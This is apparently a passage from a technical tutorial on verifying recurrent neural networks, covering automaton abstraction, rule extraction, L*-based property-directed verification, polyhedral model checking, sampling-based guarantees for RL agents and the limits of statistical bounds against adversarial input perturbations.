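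### Replacing the network with an automaton

If the small network with a = 0.5 receives only zeros and ones, and an alarm sounds when its output is at least 0.5, the alarm depends only on the last two inputs, even though the hidden state can take infinitely many values between 0 and 2. If the last input is 1, the output is at least 1. If the last two are 1 followed by 0, it is at least 0.5. If both are 0, it is below 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A three-state DFA therefore gives the same answers as the network. Its states record whether the last 1 came at the latest step, one step earlier, or before that.

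This DFA makes robustness easy to check. If a string of any length ends in 11, the alarm stays on after any single insertion, deletion or replacement, but two replacements can turn it off.

For a trained network, nobody knows such a DFA in advance, and one may not exist. An RNN can, for example, accept exactly the strings with as many zeros as ones, which no DFA can do because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states.

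Suppose a network must not accept any string from a forbidden set, and we have a DFA that only approximates the network. If the DFA accepts a forbidden string, we have to run the network on that string, because the network may reject it. If the DFA accepts no forbidden string, the network is safe as long as the DFA accepts every string that the network accepts. No algorithm can check this condition for all RNNs. If the DFA accepts nothing, the condition holds only if the network also accepts nothing, and the lecture notes by Bollig include a proof that it is undecidable whether an RNN accepts nothing.

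### An automaton as the judge of labels

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a DFA to judge the correct label. It defines an RNN as failing at a string if some nearby string has the same correct label but the network labels the two strings differently. The network is therefore allowed to change its answer when the correct answer changes. The paper works with the Tomita grammars, seven rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as "no three zeros in a row". Each rule has a known DFA.

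They also defined an average edit distance between the accepted and rejected strings of a grammar. For each accepted string of length N, they took the edit distance to the nearest rejected string of that length, and averaged over all accepted strings. They did the same for the rejected strings, took the mean of the two averages, and let N grow. Under the rule "only ones", the one accepted string is one edit from a rejected string, while a rejected string needs one edit per zero, or about N/2 on average. The mean is about (1 + N/2)/2, which is 4 for N = 14 and grows without limit. For the rule "an even number of zeros and an even number of ones", the mean is 1.

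Wang and colleagues treat a small average distance as a sign that a grammar is hard to learn robustly. But the average is not a safe radius, because in the "only ones" grammar every accepted string is one edit away from rejection. In four of the seven grammars, almost any edit to an accepted string changes its correct label, so Wang and colleagues tested robustness only on the other three.

The test strings had 200 digits, much longer than those used in training. A string of that length has at most 602 others within one edit, so a computer can check them all. Across five network designs, at least 96% of the strings withstood every edit tried, except that for the plain RNN on one grammar, only 4% of the accepted strings did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its failure to generalize to long strings.

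These tests used the grammars' true DFAs. When the true rule is unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest extracting a DFA from the network. Their method clusters the hidden states, keeps the most common transitions between clusters, and simplifies the result. It worked best on second-order RNNs, which multiply the input and the hidden state together. It recovered the correct DFA from these networks in 75% of attempts on average. On the two grammars with an average distance of 1, it never recovered the correct DFA from a plain RNN, an LSTM or a GRU.

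An extracted DFA is also a poor reference for testing the network it came from. If it matches the network perfectly, it has the same mistakes, so the test finds no failures. Testing against an independent specification avoids this problem.

### Learning and checking in one loop

*Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) combines extraction and checking in one loop. The loop uses L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns a DFA from the labels of strings it selects.

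1. L* runs the RNN on chosen strings and proposes a DFA that agrees with the answers.
2. An exact check looks for a forbidden string that the DFA accepts.
3. If there is one, the program runs the RNN on it. If the RNN accepts it too, the program reports a counterexample and stops. Otherwise L* uses the string to correct the DFA.
4. If there is none, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the RNN accepts and the DFA rejects. L* uses any such string to correct the DFA. If the sample contains none, the program reports that the property holds.

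To check robustness around a string that the network accepts, the program swaps the network's "accept" and "reject" answers and checks that the swapped network accepts no string in the ball around it. A DFA can recognize a Hamming or Levenshtein ball, or the union of the balls around infinitely many strings, such as all those ending in 11. The method needs no access to the weights, but the loop may never end.

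A reported counterexample is always real, while a report that the property holds is statistical. The program draws

```
n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)
```

random strings in step 4. If the property passes, then with confidence 1 − γ, a random string violates it with probability below ε. This works because step 2 has shown that the DFA rejects every forbidden string. Any forbidden string that the RNN accepts is therefore one that step 4 could have found.

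For ε = γ = 0.0005, the formula requires 16.6 million strings. This is more than step 4 needs, because the formula is designed to estimate any share, while step 4 passes only if it finds nothing. In their experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore used only (ln(1/γ) + (k + 1)·ln 2)/ε strings for a test in the loop that follows k earlier ones, which is about 16,600 for the first test. The term with k halves the permitted chance of error with each test, so the total over all rounds stays below γ.

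They trained 30 LSTMs to imitate random DFAs with up to 30 states and checked 138 properties:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average runs of the RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Combined loop | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The loop was the fastest method, but it missed at least 13 violations that random sampling found. Its short counterexamples can also reveal a pattern of violations. In the counterexample abcee, the letters abce formed a cycle in the DFA, and repeating that cycle any number of times from 1 to 100 gave another violation. The program found such patterns for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

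For robustness, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested strings of 50 to 500 letters at distances from 1 to 5. On two artificial languages, the loop took 15.7 seconds on average, and random edits alone took 24.0 seconds. Every network passed, but the tests were easy because the permitted changes never affected the correct label. In one language, for instance, a string is correct if its length is even, and a Hamming change does not alter its length. The experiment therefore compares speed but gives little evidence of the ability to find failures.

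Their definition of robustness also has a weakness, because ε refers to the probability of a violation among all strings, not among those in the ball. About 2.4 million binary strings lie within five replacements of a given string of 50 letters, but there are about 10^15 strings of that length. Even if the network misclassified every string in the ball, a random string would be a violation with a probability of at most about two in a billion, far below the ε of 0.01 in the experiment. The certificate is informative only if the samples come from inside the ball, as they did in the two sampling methods used for comparison.

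### What came after the loop

The choice of samples also affects how many mistakes the loop finds. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of drawing the strings in step 4, with a limit of five minutes per property. Sampling guided by the DFA found 109 mistakes, plain random sampling found 94, and a search guided by the RNN's scores found 30.

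*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method that learns a DFA only for the forbidden strings that the network accepts. If the learned set is empty, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Otherwise, the network certainly violates the property, and the method returns examples.

All these methods need a finite alphabet, so they suit event codes better than real-valued readings. Liang, Liu and colleagues also object, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, that sampling through an automaton cannot establish whether a whole region of inputs is robust. Their 2024 tool first tries to prove the property and, if the proof fails, estimates how often it holds.

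The tool works with ReLU networks and fixed sequence lengths. It represents the reachable outputs by polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, and encloses these in simpler polyhedra with fewer corners. If the enclosing regions contain only permitted outputs, this proves the property. Otherwise the tool traces forbidden outputs backwards to check whether any permitted input produces them. To estimate a share, it samples points in the output region and keeps those it can trace back to a permitted input.

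Liang and colleagues tested five small networks with random weights, the largest with 34 hidden units, on sequences of three to six steps. Robustness checks took between 1 and 15 seconds on average. In one network, raising a particular reading by up to 0.05 never changed the label. With a limit of 0.1, the label changed for some inputs, and an estimated 70.5% of the outputs kept it. The paper gives the number of samples needed for a chosen error and confidence, but reports its estimates without error margins. Longer sequences are difficult because the number of corners can roughly square at each step of the calculation.

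The estimated share is a share of the output region's volume, which can differ greatly from the share of inputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, a network returns x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.9), and only outputs up to 0.9 are correct. The network is correct on 90% of inputs, but its outputs range from 0 to 1.9, so only 47% of the output range is correct.

### Estimating failures over an agent's possible histories

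*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, applies sampling to networks that control agents. An agent can reach the same grid square by many routes, and each route may leave a different hidden state. The paper estimates what share of these hidden states would make the agent do something undesired, such as move into an obstacle. This differs from robustness to noisy readings because the current observation is fixed and the history varies.

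Most combinations of hidden values never occur in practice. The method, RNN-ProVe, therefore records hidden states during training and uses them to train a classifier that recognizes feasible ones. It then draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and runs the network on the rest. The stated error margin is the sum of the classifier's error rate on held-out data, the uncertainty of that rate, and the sampling error. For a total margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that errs 1% of the time, the method needs about 10,400 held-out examples and the same number of feasible hidden states.

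The table gives the results for one million random hidden states per task, at a stated confidence of 99%. In the last two tasks, two agents push a box together.

| Task | GRU units | Estimated violations | Error margin (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 0.027 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 0.021 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 0.022 s |
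| Box pushing, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 0.018 s |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 0.048 s |

A comparison method based on POPQORN's linear bounds gave similar estimates for the two smallest grids (1.43% and 13.01%) but took 216 and 1,051 seconds. It did not finish the 16 × 16 grid within 45 minutes. Random sampling without the classifier gave much higher rates on the three navigation tasks (23.9%, 21.2% and 4.9%) because it included hidden states that never occur.

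In the last three rows the margin is larger than the estimate, so the guarantee does not rule out a violation rate of zero. The margin also depends on the classifier being as accurate on random hidden states as on held-out ones. On the 16 × 16 grid the classifier's error rate was 1.64%, and only about one random state in eight passed the filter. If the classifier had wrongly accepted 1.64% of all random states, about 13% of those that passed would have been infeasible, which could shift the estimate by far more than 2.61 points.

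The paper argues that a worst-case answer is often uninformative for such agents, because two policies can both fail somewhere and still differ greatly in how often they fail. Its heat map of the 8 × 8 grid shows where failures cluster, which a yes-or-no answer would not. But RNN-ProVe gives every feasible hidden state equal weight, however often the agent reaches it, so a violation rate of 13% does not mean that the agent fails on 13% of its visits.

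### What 3,000 samples without a failure prove

The simplest statistical guarantee needs neither an automaton nor a classifier. Draw n independent sequences from a ball and run the network on each. If a share p or more of the ball violated the property, the chance of seeing no violation would be at most (1 − p)^n. So if none appears, the violating share is below p with confidence

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
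```

For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, the confidence is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The network's size affects only how long each run takes. The formula of Khmelnitsky and colleagues would require about 1.8 million samples for the same p and confidence.

As with the 10,000 random test sequences discussed earlier, this bounds a probability only under the distribution that produced the samples, and an attacker needs only one violating sequence. Suppose the small network with a = 0.9 reads 100 values of 1, each of which can move by up to 0.1. The undisturbed output is about 10, and an alarm sounds if it drops below 9.2. If the disturbances are independent and uniform, high and low readings mostly cancel, so the chance of an alarm is less than one in ten trillion and no realistic number of samples would find a failure. But an attacker can lower every reading to 0.9, which brings the output down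 to 9.0.

The statistical claim in this example is correct but does not protect against the attacker. More samples would not help much, just as millions of random pairs gave poor estimates of the Lipschitz constant for long sequences. Randomized deletion also relies on samples, but its certificate covers every string within the radius.

One reply is that many systems face noise and no attacker. If a sensor's errors really are independent and uniform, its owner needs to know the failure rate, and requiring a worst-case proof would rule out a network that works but fails once in ten trillion cases. The acceptable rate depends on the use. A monitor that checks one sequence per minute could fail more than once a day at a rate of 0.1%.

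The reply depends on sampling from the noise that the sensor actually produces. Real errors are often correlated. For example, a badly calibrated sensor can read 0.1 too low at every step, which is the disturbance the attacker chose. Samples with independent errors would almost never include it, so the test has to sample whole sequences of errors, including constant offsets and slow drift.
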